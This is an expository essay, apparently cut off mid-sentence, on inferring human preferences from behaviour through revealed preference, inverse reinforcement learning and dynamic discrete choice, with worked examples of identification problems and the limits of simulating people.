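# Inferring human preferences from behaviour without an exact model of the human

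## What it takes to read preferences off behaviour

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. It always rests on an assumption about how wants lead to actions, because most actions fit several wants. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman give an example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Alice goes out for lunch and takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe, but she turns off before she gets there and eats at a donut shop. Another donut shop was closer to where she started.

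Evans and colleagues showed 31 people this walk, told them nothing about Alice's tastes or knowledge, and asked for an explanation. Some wrote that she might like the second donut shop better than the first, some that she did not know about the closer one, and others that she had meant to eat at the cafe but gave in to temptation on the way past. Perhaps she was also just following a daily habit. Someone who wanted to help her would leave her alone if she preferred the second shop, tell her about the closer one if she did not know of it, and suggest a route without donut shops if she had been tempted. The walk does rule out some preferences. Temptation can explain it only if Alice values the cafe above the donuts, since otherwise she would not have set out for it, and only if the difference is small enough for a nearby donut to overcome.

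Economists took up the problem first. Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* traces the term "revealed preference" to his 1938 article. Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off, and he worked out when this is possible. *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands, 2014) describes what grew from this work as a broad framework containing several sharply different theories.

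Inferring preferences from choices takes a more complex model when the consequences arrive later. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month a bus came into the shop, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and a replacement engine, as Iskhakov describes it in a teaching notebook. Rust modelled him as a forward-looking manager and looked for the costs that best explained his record of replacements. This method, called structural estimation, estimates the preferences and beliefs behind choices, whereas other econometrics summarises the choices themselves. The branch that models forward-looking people choosing among finitely many options is called dynamic discrete choice.

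In computer science, Ng and Russell (2000) asked, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, either to teach a machine a skill or to find out what a natural system is optimising. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses reinforcement learning, in which a machine receives the rewards and has to find the behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard modern versions of IRL and dynamic discrete choice are the same probabilistic model described in different terms. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, however, econometricians mainly want to predict how people would respond to untried policies, while IRL researchers mainly want agents that can perform a task.

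### The parts of a decision model

In Zurcher's job, the situation $s$ is the mileage on the bus in front of him, and the action $a$ is to maintain the engine or replace it. A *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives a score to each action in each situation. Zurcher's scores are mostly costs, because a new engine is expensive today and an old one brings repair bills and the risk of a breakdown. *Transition probabilities* $p(s'|s,a)$ give the chance of each next situation $s'$, given the present one and the action taken. Mileage rises after maintenance and returns to zero after a replacement. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward that comes one period later. A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ describes behaviour in full by giving the probability of each action in each situation, which here is the chance that Zurcher replaces the engine at each mileage.

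From these pieces an analyst can compute what an action is worth once its later consequences count too:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the discounted value of the state the action leads to, assuming the person chooses as well as possible from then on.

What remains is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. This is the *behavioural model*. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it the "planner", and they put into it all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias. The simplest behavioural model has the person always take the action with the highest $Q^*$. Real records contradict it at once, because the same person in the same recorded situation does one thing in March and another in April. The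 usual repair is *Boltzmann rationality*, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

Better actions are exponentially more likely, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses them. Suppose one of two actions is worth one unit more than the other. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks the better one half the time, at $\beta = 1$ about 73% of the time, and at $\beta = 5$ more than 99% of the time.

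The formula does not specify why choices vary. One reading is that the person aims for the best action and sometimes makes an error. Econometricians usually assume instead that the person makes no errors and sees things the analyst does not. Zurcher, for example, knew much more about each bus than its mileage, and may have heard a rattle in one engine. In the entropy-based versions of IRL, the person gets a bonus for keeping choices random. For a single choice with no later consequences, all three readings can yield the same probabilities. Over a sequence of choices, the econometric and entropy readings both replace the maximum in the equation for $Q^*$ with a smoothed maximum, and Kang shows that no record of situations and actions can distinguish those two. Which reading is correct still matters to anyone judging how well Zurcher did, because replacing an engine early was right if it really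 had a rattle but wasteful if his attention had slipped.

### What unlimited data could show

Two kinds of ignorance can prevent us from inferring a reward function from behaviour, and more data reduces only one of them. Suppose a commuter chooses each morning between train and bus, her choice has no consequences beyond that morning, and she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$. If she takes the train on 73 mornings out of 100, the Boltzmann formula puts the reward for the train about one unit above the reward for the bus. A hundred mornings is a small sample, so the gap could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5. Narrowing that range is a problem of *estimation*, and more data helps. After 10,000 mornings at the same rate, the range shrinks to between 0.95 and 1.04.

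The analyst cannot tell from any number of mornings whether the two rewards are 1 and 0 or 11 and 10, because both pairs produce the same policy. If $\beta$ is also unknown, a gap of one half with a $\beta$ of 2 fits exactly as well as a gap of one with a $\beta$ of 1. *Identification* is the question of what unlimited data could and could not determine. From the start, Ng and Russell treated it separately from the problem of limited data. Two of their algorithms take the entire policy as known and a third uses a finite set of observed trajectories, but all three face what they called degeneracy, meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. An extreme example is the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal.

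The *identified set* contains every reward function that would remain possible even with unlimited data. If $f$ is the assumed behavioural model and $\pi$ the observed policy, it is the set of all reward functions $R$ with $f(R) = \pi$. If the analyst allows a family of models instead of one, the set contains every reward function that yields $\pi$ under at least one of them. Weaker assumptions can therefore enlarge the set but never shrink it. *Point identification* means that the set contains a single reward function, up to harmless changes such as adding a constant to every reward or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number. If more than one remains after allowing for such changes, this is called *partial identification*.

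All of this depends on $f$, which may be wrong. In Skalse and Abate's account, a process $g$ turns the person's true reward function $R^*$ into behaviour, while the analyst assumes $f$ and settles on some reward function $R_H$ with $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. *Misspecification* means that $f$ and $g$ differ. Evans and colleagues give the example of a man who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An analyst who assumes noisy optimality will conclude that he likes smoking, and ten more years of records will only make the analyst more certain. A misspecified model can thus give a single, precise answer that is false, whereas partial identification at least keeps the true reward function in the set of candidates.

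Another experiment by the same group shows how much the inferred preference can depend on the choice of $f$. The data were three lunches eaten by a fictional diner, two at a donut shop and one at the vegetarian cafe. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model, which allows for temptation and for people who plan around it, assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Because the diner is fictional, the experiment can't show which inference is correct. It measured agreement with ordinary human judgement, and the researchers list finding a different standard as a priority for further work.

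Skalse and Abate think that no behavioural model will be accurate enough to remove the problem of misspecification, at least outside very narrow domains. A complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, behavioural psychology and artificial intelligence, whereas most IRL algorithms assume some simple form of noisy optimality. Findings from psychology can bring the assumed model $f$ closer to the true one, $g$, but the two will not match exactly, so an analyst needs to know how large an error in the inferred rewards a given error in the model produces.

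### Three ways a person can fail to be simulable

A person is *simulable* if an analyst could compute exactly what that person would do in any situation. No analyst can do this for a human. The objection that people cannot be simulated includes three different problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

Sometimes the analyst cannot predict the behaviour because the records cover only the situations that happened to arise. A log of someone's driving in the city, for example, doesn't show what she would do on a country road. More observation helps, particularly in a wider range of situations.

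A different problem is that an observer can predict behaviour without being able to explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann start from an observer who already knows a person's whole policy and so would learn nothing from watching longer. The person is simulable, but the observer doesn't know how the policy divides into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person goes about getting it. They prove that, with no assumption about the planner, every reward function is compatible with the policy. A neural network trained on years of the smoker's purchases might come close to this observer's position. It could forecast very well when he will buy cigarettes, but more purchase data would only improve the forecasts, without showing whether he wants the cigarettes.

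The remaining problem is that an analyst may have a full causal model of the person and still be unable to compute what it implies. Inference makes this harder, because the standard methods solve the whole decision problem again for every candidate reward function they try. Rawat and Rust give the number of operations for a problem with $|S|$ situations and $|A|$ actions. One sweep of the simplest solution method takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations. A faster method needs only a few rounds, but each takes on the order of $|S|^3$. A model that describes a household by six quantities, such as savings, income and health, with ten levels each, has a million situations. One sweep then takes roughly $10^{12}$ operations per action, and one round of the faster method takes roughly $10^{18}$.

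Better programming cannot remove the difficulty in general. Rawat and Rust report a lower bound that Chow and Tsitsiklis proved in 1989 for problems with $d_s$ continuous state variables and $d_c$ continuous choice variables. To compute the value function to within an error $\varepsilon$, the number of operations in the worst case grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2d_s + d_c},$$

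and this holds for any possible algorithm. With three state variables and one choice variable the exponent is 7, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 128. Each further state variable adds 2 to the exponent. Patience also raises the cost, since $1-\gamma$ shrinks as the person gives more weight to the future.

The bound concerns the worst case, and a particular person's problem may be much easier. Rawat and Rust note that special structure can help, for instance when the person picks from a short list of options. Neural-network approximations have solved very large problems in practice, though without a proof that the bound doesn't apply to them, and some econometric estimators avoid solving the problem repeatedly. The computational limit also applies to the person being studied. If no algorithm can solve the problem in reasonable time, Zurcher or the household did not solve it either,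 and used a method that takes less computation. Rawat and Rust reach a similar conclusion from chess and Go. Because the program AlphaZero beats every human player, people cannot be perfect optimisers, and there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not. An analyst who did all the computation would thus learn how an ideal agent with a given reward function behaves, but would still have to find out how far the actual person departs from it.

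### Why imitation can do without the true preferences

A machine that only has to do what an expert does doesn't need to know what the expert wants. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. For a driver, the features might be speed, distance to other cars and time spent on the verge. If the machine's driving produces the same expected total for each feature as the expert's, it gets the same expected reward whatever the weights are. Their algorithm therefore comes close to the expert's performance, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

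The argument fails when someone wants to judge the behaviour or predict it under new conditions. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past records could not show what Danes would do under a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences, computed the effects of other tax rates, and found that lowering the tax on new cars while raising the tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, increase revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A summary of people's purchases cannot show whether they would be better off, because that depends on what they want.

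AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, has an even stronger need to do this. Armstrong and Mindermann say that learning a reward function is better than copying a policy when the system must outperform people, work in new environments, or be open to inspection. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction. An inferred reward function used for imitation can be false as long as it helps the system copy behaviour, but one used to understand a person's motives must capture them as faithfully as possible. A system that learned to shop by copying the smoker would keep buying his cigarettes. To serve him, it would have to separate what he wants from the cravings and lapses in his record, and perfect predictions of his behaviour alone would not tell it how.

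## What a perfect simulation of a person would still leave open

A complete simulator of the man who smokes every day and wishes to quit would predict exactly what he does next, given any history of what he has seen and heard. Paul Christiano described a case like this in a 2015 essay and called it the easy goal inference problem. The analyst has the person's full policy as a lookup table, plus unlimited computing power, and has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Scarce data and slow algorithms are no longer obstacles, but Christiano still thought the general problem was wide open.

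The table covers speech as well as purchases. An analyst could look up what the smoker would say about quitting if asked after a good night's sleep, or after a month of reading about lung cancer. But his answers are also behaviour. If he swears at midnight that he will quit and lights a cigarette at breakfast, the table contains both entries but doesn't identify either as the mistake.

A machine meant to do better than the person it learns from needs to know which of that person's actions are mistakes. More accurate models are usually better, but Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a human only lets the machine imitate that human. Any improvement has to come from the error model, the part of the behavioural model that determines which actions to keep and which to discard, which he calls "the main affair". Accuracy can't settle which error model to use. If a smoker keeps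 promising to quit, a model that treats the cigarettes as lapses and one that treats the promises as idle talk can predict the same behaviour. Christiano doubts that a full account of human imperfection would be any easier to write than a full account of human behaviour. He grants that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains such as driving, though probably not for designing a city or running a company.

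### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that a fully known policy is compatible with every reward function. In their set-up, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a planner (behavioural model) $p$ and a reward function $R$ are *compatible* if $p(R)=\dot\pi$, where $\dot\pi$ is the person's policy. The planner that returns $\dot\pi$ whatever reward function it receives is therefore compatible with every $R$.

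Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial, and nobody would offer that planner as a description of a human being. The proof matters because no observation rules the planner out. If the analyst knew that the person acted optimally, watching him in many different environments would narrow down his rewards. Without that knowledge, it may not help, because a planner that ignores rewards can reproduce whatever he does in each environment. Choosing a planner in advance and checking it against his behaviour tests it only weakly, because it passes if any reward function makes it produce his policy.

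The same difficulty appears in a statistical treatment. To work out how well a reward function explains the behaviour, the analyst has to average over planners:

$$P(\pi|R)=\sum_{p} P(\pi|R,p)\,P(p).$$

The term $P(p)$ is a prior over planners, and the left-hand side is undefined without it. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's argument that facts about what is don't imply any conclusion about what ought to be.

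### One cigarette and five explanations

Suppose the smoker can smoke or refrain at ten each morning, and he always smokes. Five planner-reward pairs produce this behaviour. The numbers in the last two are made up.

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for refraining | How the planner arrives at smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Returns "smoke" for every reward function |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
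| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Craving | 0 | 0.5 | Adds 0.8 to smoking, then takes the higher total |
| Negated craving | 0 | −0.5 | Reverses the sign of both rewards, adds 0.8 to smoking, then takes the higher total |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. All three work for any policy, however long. The greedy pair, for instance, uses a reward function $R_{\dot\pi}$ that gives 1 to whatever the person would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. This reward function restates the policy as rewards, so it never counts anything the person does as a mistake.

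The right way to help him depends heavily on which explanation is correct. A helper should keep him supplied if the greedy account is right, but help him quit if the craving account is. If the anti-greedy account were right, every morning he would be getting what he likes least, and if the indifferent one were right, nothing the helper did would matter to him.

A helper that cannot tell these accounts apart might look for a cautious course that does tolerably well under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how little caution can achieve. Let $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from situation $s$ under reward function $R$, and $V_R^{*}(s)$ the most that any policy could expect. The regret of $\pi$ is the difference,

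$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)=V_R^{*}(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s),$$

and for every policy $\pi$ the helper might follow,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s).$$

Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the greatest regret possible. Suppose it must choose once between buying cigarettes and buying nicotine patches. The greatest possible regret is 2, which occurs when it buys something worth −1 and the alternative was worth 1. If it buys cigarettes with probability $q$, its worst-case regret is the larger of $2q$ and $2(1-q)$, which is never below 1. Tossing a coin minimises the worst-case regret, but that minimum is still 1, half the greatest possible.

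The maximum is over every reward function, including many implausible ones. The bound no longer applies once the helper can exclude some of them, so the open question is what could justify doing so.

### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K$ of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Take any compatible pair $(p,R)$. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for $\dot\pi$. A program for $\dot\pi$, in turn, needs only a short addition to output the indifferent planner $p_{\dot\pi}$ (ignore the input and return $\dot\pi$) together with a reward of zero. Combining the two steps gives

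$$K(p_{\dot\pi},0)\;\le\;K(p,R)+c$$

for every compatible pair, with a small constant $c$. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs satisfy the same inequality. No explanation of the person, including the true one, can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann think that any explanation people would accept is much more complex, but they argue for this without proving it. Such an explanation would have to record how strong each bias is in each situation. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable explanation would also have to settle matters on which people disagree, and settling each one adds information that the policy does not contain. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour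 in systematically different ways. In another, people differed over which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The complexity could all be in the planner, and the reward function could be fairly simple. But looking for the simplest reward function would not help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest one possible, which is zero everywhere.

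Simplicity barely distinguishes a reward from its negation, even if the conjecture about complexity is false. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that reverses the sign of the rewards and then applies $p$. If $(p,R)$ is compatible with the policy, so is $(-p,-R)$, and the second description is only a couple of minus signs longer. The craving pair and its negation in the table are an example. Even if a measure of simplicity eliminated all three degenerate pairs, the analyst still could not tell whether the smoker wants to refrain or wants the opposite.

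These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the right planner and reward function, which would make the right answer the simplest. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as running a planner or flipping a sign have short programs. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem. Being able to choose the language doesn't help the analyst much, however, because building one that favours the right answer requires knowing the right answer.

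Other measures of complexity do little better. A penalty on running time would count against the greedy pair, whose planner has to run the whole policy once for each available action, but it would not rule out the indifferent pair, whose planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures, such as the indifferent pair for some situations and the greedy pair for the rest. In a note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, Rohin Shah compares the simplicity rule to regularisation, the complexity penalty commonly used in machine learning. He says the proof does not clearly apply to every such penalty, though he takes it as a sign that they would fail too.

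### People mostly agree about who is making a mistake

All this seems to imply that people can't work out what others want, yet they do so every day, even when the other person's actions fail, as Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions, not learned from observation, about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

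In one example, a poker player has a full house, and her opponent can beat her only with one particular pair of cards. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with her opponent, want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confident play that he has the winning cards. In practice, anyone could find out which by watching how she reacts when she sees his hand, or by listening to what she tells her friends. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that such evidence persuades us only because we already model other people in a narrow and widely shared way. An agent could want love and still behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants money, though we wouldn't consider it human. He concludes that learning human values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", by extracting the assumptions that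 people already use to interpret each other and building them into the machine.

Commenters on the post doubted that this makes the task easier, because the rules by which people judge one another are also products of the brain, and behaviour doesn't determine them any better than it determines preferences. Armstrong agreed that extracting the rules is no easier, though he did not think the problem was insoluble. He saw a practical advantage in having the rules, since a machine could apply them to anyone instead of learning only one person's values.

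A more serious worry is that people can agree and still be wrong. One commenter said he would reject any design that assumed he was right about another person's values just because his current picture of that person implied them, since he might have bad information or confused ideas. Agreement is also limited, as only a slim majority of Evans and colleagues' judges thought the fictional diner preferred the cafe. Shared judgement seems good enough to rule out the anti-greedy smoker, but it helps much less when people disagree about what counts as a lapse, which is often when a helper most needs to know.

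### How much has to be assumed

The theorem shows that some normative assumption is necessary, but not that it has to be long or detailed. A critic commenting on Armstrong's post thought a few obvious assumptions would be enough. That morning he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that any explanation on which he wanted to be stabbed is absurd, and that a large data set of such cases would rule out most of the harmful reward functions. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that the space of them is vast, and that adding examples until only the right one is left amounts to writing it by hand. The disagreement was left unresolved because the critic had no worked-out set of constraints to offer and Armstrong could not prove that a short set must fail.

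Constraints that seem harmless can also give wrong answers. Another suggestion in that discussion was to require that people do much better than chance by their own reward function. Over the smoker's whole life, this probably gets the sign of his reward function right, since he mostly eats when hungry and looks before crossing the road. But it picks the wrong explanation when applied only to the ten o'clock cigarette. If refraining is worth 0.5 to him and smoking is worth nothing, he does worse than chance by smoking every time, so the rule excludes the craving account and keeps its negation.

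A short assumption can still be enough to identify a complicated reward function. Suppose a robot's program has one module that scores outcomes and another that searches for the action with the best score. We can say in one sentence that the robot wants whatever the scoring module rates highly, even if that module is a million lines long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model people as planners that search for a while, act, and then plan again, which lets them attribute some failures to stopping the search too early. This assumption is also short, but it covers only one source of error. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for an approach between assuming nothing and assuming a fixed model such as Boltzmann rationality, in which researchers make minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward and infer the rest from data, but nobody knows yet how few assumptions would be enough.

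### Whether the brain excludes the degenerate pairs

Another reply is that a planner and a reward function should describe what happens inside a person, and that the degenerate pairs are false as descriptions of a brain. If the indifferent pair were true, changing how much the smoker valued his health would not change his behaviour, a causal claim that an experiment could in principle refute. The theorem concerns only policies, so it does not rule out such evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this point and write two short programs for the poker player. One estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she is likely to win, while the other estimates them from her opponent's manner and calls if she is likely to lose. Both programs call with the full house, but anyone reading the code would say that the player wants money in the first and love in the second.

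However, the reader of the code has to trust that variables with names such as "probability of winning" mean what those names suggest, and neurons have no labels. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* gave an example of how interpreting neurons could go wrong. When someone imagines another person, the imaginer's brain contains a model of that person's likes and dislikes, and an analyst would need some rule for excluding those when working out what the imaginer wants.

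Even a complete and well-labelled mechanism may not settle what an agent wants. Armstrong describes an agent that can press either of two buttons, while an outside observer controls a third. The agent's whole program is to press its first button until the observer presses the third, then switch to its second button, and switch back if the observer presses again. One could hold that the agent wants to press the first button and that the observer's button overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery might. Or perhaps it wants to press the second button, and the observer frees it from some constraint. The observer's button might instead change what the agent enjoys. A commenter objected that biology could help decide for a real organism, for instance if pressing the third button damaged it. That may be so, but it assumes that the organism does not want to be damaged. Evidence about internal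 processes can rule out explanations that misdescribe the mechanism, but choosing among the rest still requires a normative assumption.

### Centaur and the progress of prediction

No simulator of an individual person exists, but prediction of human choices has improved. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychological experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues transcribed 160 experiments into plain text, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 model further on the transcripts, then tested it on participants whose choices it had not seen.

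The score depends on how much probability a model gives to the choice a participant makes. The geometric mean of that probability was about 0.64 for Centaur, 0.57 for specialised psychological models and 0.56 for Llama without the extra training. The deterministic simulator imagined above would get 1. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It also beat them when a familiar task came with a new story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships, and when a gambling task gained a third option. The data come mostly from Western, educated and fairly rich populations and leave out facts such as age and personality, so Centaur is still some way from simulating a particular smoker.

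Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, find that much of Centaur's advantage over the specialised models comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, and that it can beat those models without any description of the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to always press J. A model that followed instructions would have pressed J and predicted people's choices badly. Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models on all four tasks. It did less well than with the proper instructions, so it does make some use of them.

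Predicting the next choice is also easier than behaving like a person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with two slot machines that swap their odds halfway through a game. The rule "repeat the last choice" predicts most of what an adaptable player does, yet a player who followed it would never switch machines. When the researchers let Centaur play this game on its own, some runs never switched after the odds changed. On another task, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people did, 54 points against 53. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Namazova and colleagues did not find this pattern in Centaur's choices. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that other critics found Centaur recalls more digits than people do and reacts at superhuman speed.

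Better training might fix all of these faults, since they are failures of simulation, but it would not answer the objection that Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) raise in *Not Even Wrong*. They argue that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could fit almost any data with some regularity in it. Their example is memories that become easier to recall as time passes, which no serious theory of human memory allows. Their complaint resembles the one against planners that can produce any policy, since a model that would have fitted whatever people did gives little insight into why they did it.

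Centaur can still help researchers find better behavioural models. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, propose a strategy that people might be following, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the strategy missed. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings when a more reliable expert favoured it. After the strategy was revised to allow for this, a model simple enough to read fitted the data as well as Centaur did. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a related method, GeCCo, in which a language model writes readable psychological models as computer code, and reports that these match or exceed Centaur.

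Yet even the readable model does not show what the buyers want. It describes them as combining two rules of thumb. Someone who follows the most reliable expert may be weighing the evidence sensibly, or may be using a shortcut that leads to the worse product. A shop that wanted to help would need to know which, but the model fits equally well in either case.

### The part of the problem that simulation would solve

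A perfect simulator would fill every gap in the behavioural record and eliminate sampling error. The analyst could find out how the city driver would behave on a country road, or how many cars Danes would buy at a tax rate no government has tried, without estimating any preferences. The theorem doesn't prevent forecasts of this kind, because every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour.

Even a perfect simulation of the Danes would not settle whether they would be better off. The analyst could let the simulated Danes live under each tax for ten years and then ask them which they preferred. Their answers would be valuable, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give them against what the same people did. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which people's assessments of their own values shifted with the order of the questions. More simulation can show how the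 answers vary, but it can't establish which of them to believe.

If the analyst assumes nothing about the planner, meaning how a person's wants lead to actions, the identified set contains every reward function, whether the analyst has a perfect simulation of the person or a week of observations. Simulation narrows the set only once the analyst makes some such assumption. The more the analyst assumes, the more the missing data matter. Under a definite behavioural model, the only obstacle to identifying a driver's preferences may be the lack of data on a country road she has never taken. A complete policy would also rule out any behavioural model that could not have produced it under any reward function, but several models may remain and disagree about whether a smoker wants his cigarette.

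## Assumptions that yield a unique answer

Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models assume from the start that the person maximises expected discounted reward without error. This assumption rules out the indifferent smoker and the anti-greedy one. But we still can't tell whether the smoker wants his cigarette, because a forward-looking person may smoke for pleasure or to put off withdrawal, and his recorded behaviour can be the same in both cases.

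### From choice frequencies to long-run value

In the standard model, which Rawat and Rust set out, taking action $a$ in situation $s$ yields $R(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. The *shock* $\varepsilon(a)$ stands for whatever the person notices and the analyst misses, such as the rattle in one of Zurcher's engines. Each shock is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that keeps the algebra simple. With the scale of the shocks as the unit of reward, long-run values satisfy

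$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\ln\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a).$$

Here $V(s)$ is what the person can expect from situation $s$ before seeing the shocks. The person takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, and the chance that this is action $a$ is $\pi(a|s)=\exp\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)$, the Boltzmann formula with its noise parameter set to 1. Taking logarithms and subtracting one action from another removes $V$:

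$$\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

The analyst can thus calculate differences in long-run value from choice frequencies without knowing the rewards, discounting or transition probabilities. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, proved that a version of this inversion exists for other shock distributions, as long as the analyst knows which one applies.

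Suppose a man goes to the gym on 80% of the evenings when he could stay at home. The gap in long-run value between the two choices, counting the evening itself and everything that follows from it, is $\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4$, or 1.386. Suppose also that exercise makes him feel better the next day, that the analyst knows this is worth 2, and that nothing else in his future depends on the choice. The immediate advantage of the gym is then $1.386-2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. His 80% attendance fits both a discount factor of 0.5, which makes the immediate advantage 0.386, and one of 0.9, which makes it −0.414. In the first case he enjoys exercise more than an evening at home, and in the second he enjoys it less but goes because he will feel better the next day.

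### Counting what is missing

Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, show that the model has fewer equations than unknowns. With $J$ situations and $K$ actions, it supplies $2JK$ equations. There are $2JK+J+1$ unknowns: a reward and a long-run value for each action in each situation, an overall value $V$ for each situation, and the discount factor. For a bus with ten possible mileages and two actions, that is 40 equations for 51 unknowns. There would be even more unknowns if the transition probabilities and the shock distribution were not treated as known.

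Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out which quantities the observed choices do not determine: the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference action. Once the analyst fixes all of these, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions reproduces the choices, but fixing them at different values gives another set that fits just as well. Rust had stated the general non-uniqueness result in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar measured the degree of non-uniqueness.

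The discount factor can even be zero. Any forward-looking person behaves identically to some person who considers only the present, a result that Magnac and Thesmar credit to Manski. For the gym-goer, that person gets an immediate advantage of 1.386 from exercise.

### A reward function that always fits

One reward function fits any record perfectly, whoever produced it. It is the logarithm of the choice probabilities, $\hat R(s,a)=\ln\pi(a|s)$. To see why, suppose provisionally that $V$ is zero in every situation. Then $Q$ equals $\hat R$, and

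$$V(s)=\ln\sum_a\exp\big(\ln\pi(a|s)\big)=\ln\sum_a\pi(a|s)=\ln 1=0,$$

which confirms the supposition. The predicted choice probabilities are $\exp(\ln\pi(a|s))$, which is just $\pi(a|s)$. For the gym-goer the formula gives −0.223 for going and −1.609 for staying at home. Like the reward function of the greedy planner, it restates the policy as rewards, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the analyst has found what the person wants.

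The other reward functions that fit are related to one another in a simple way. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each situation, and define

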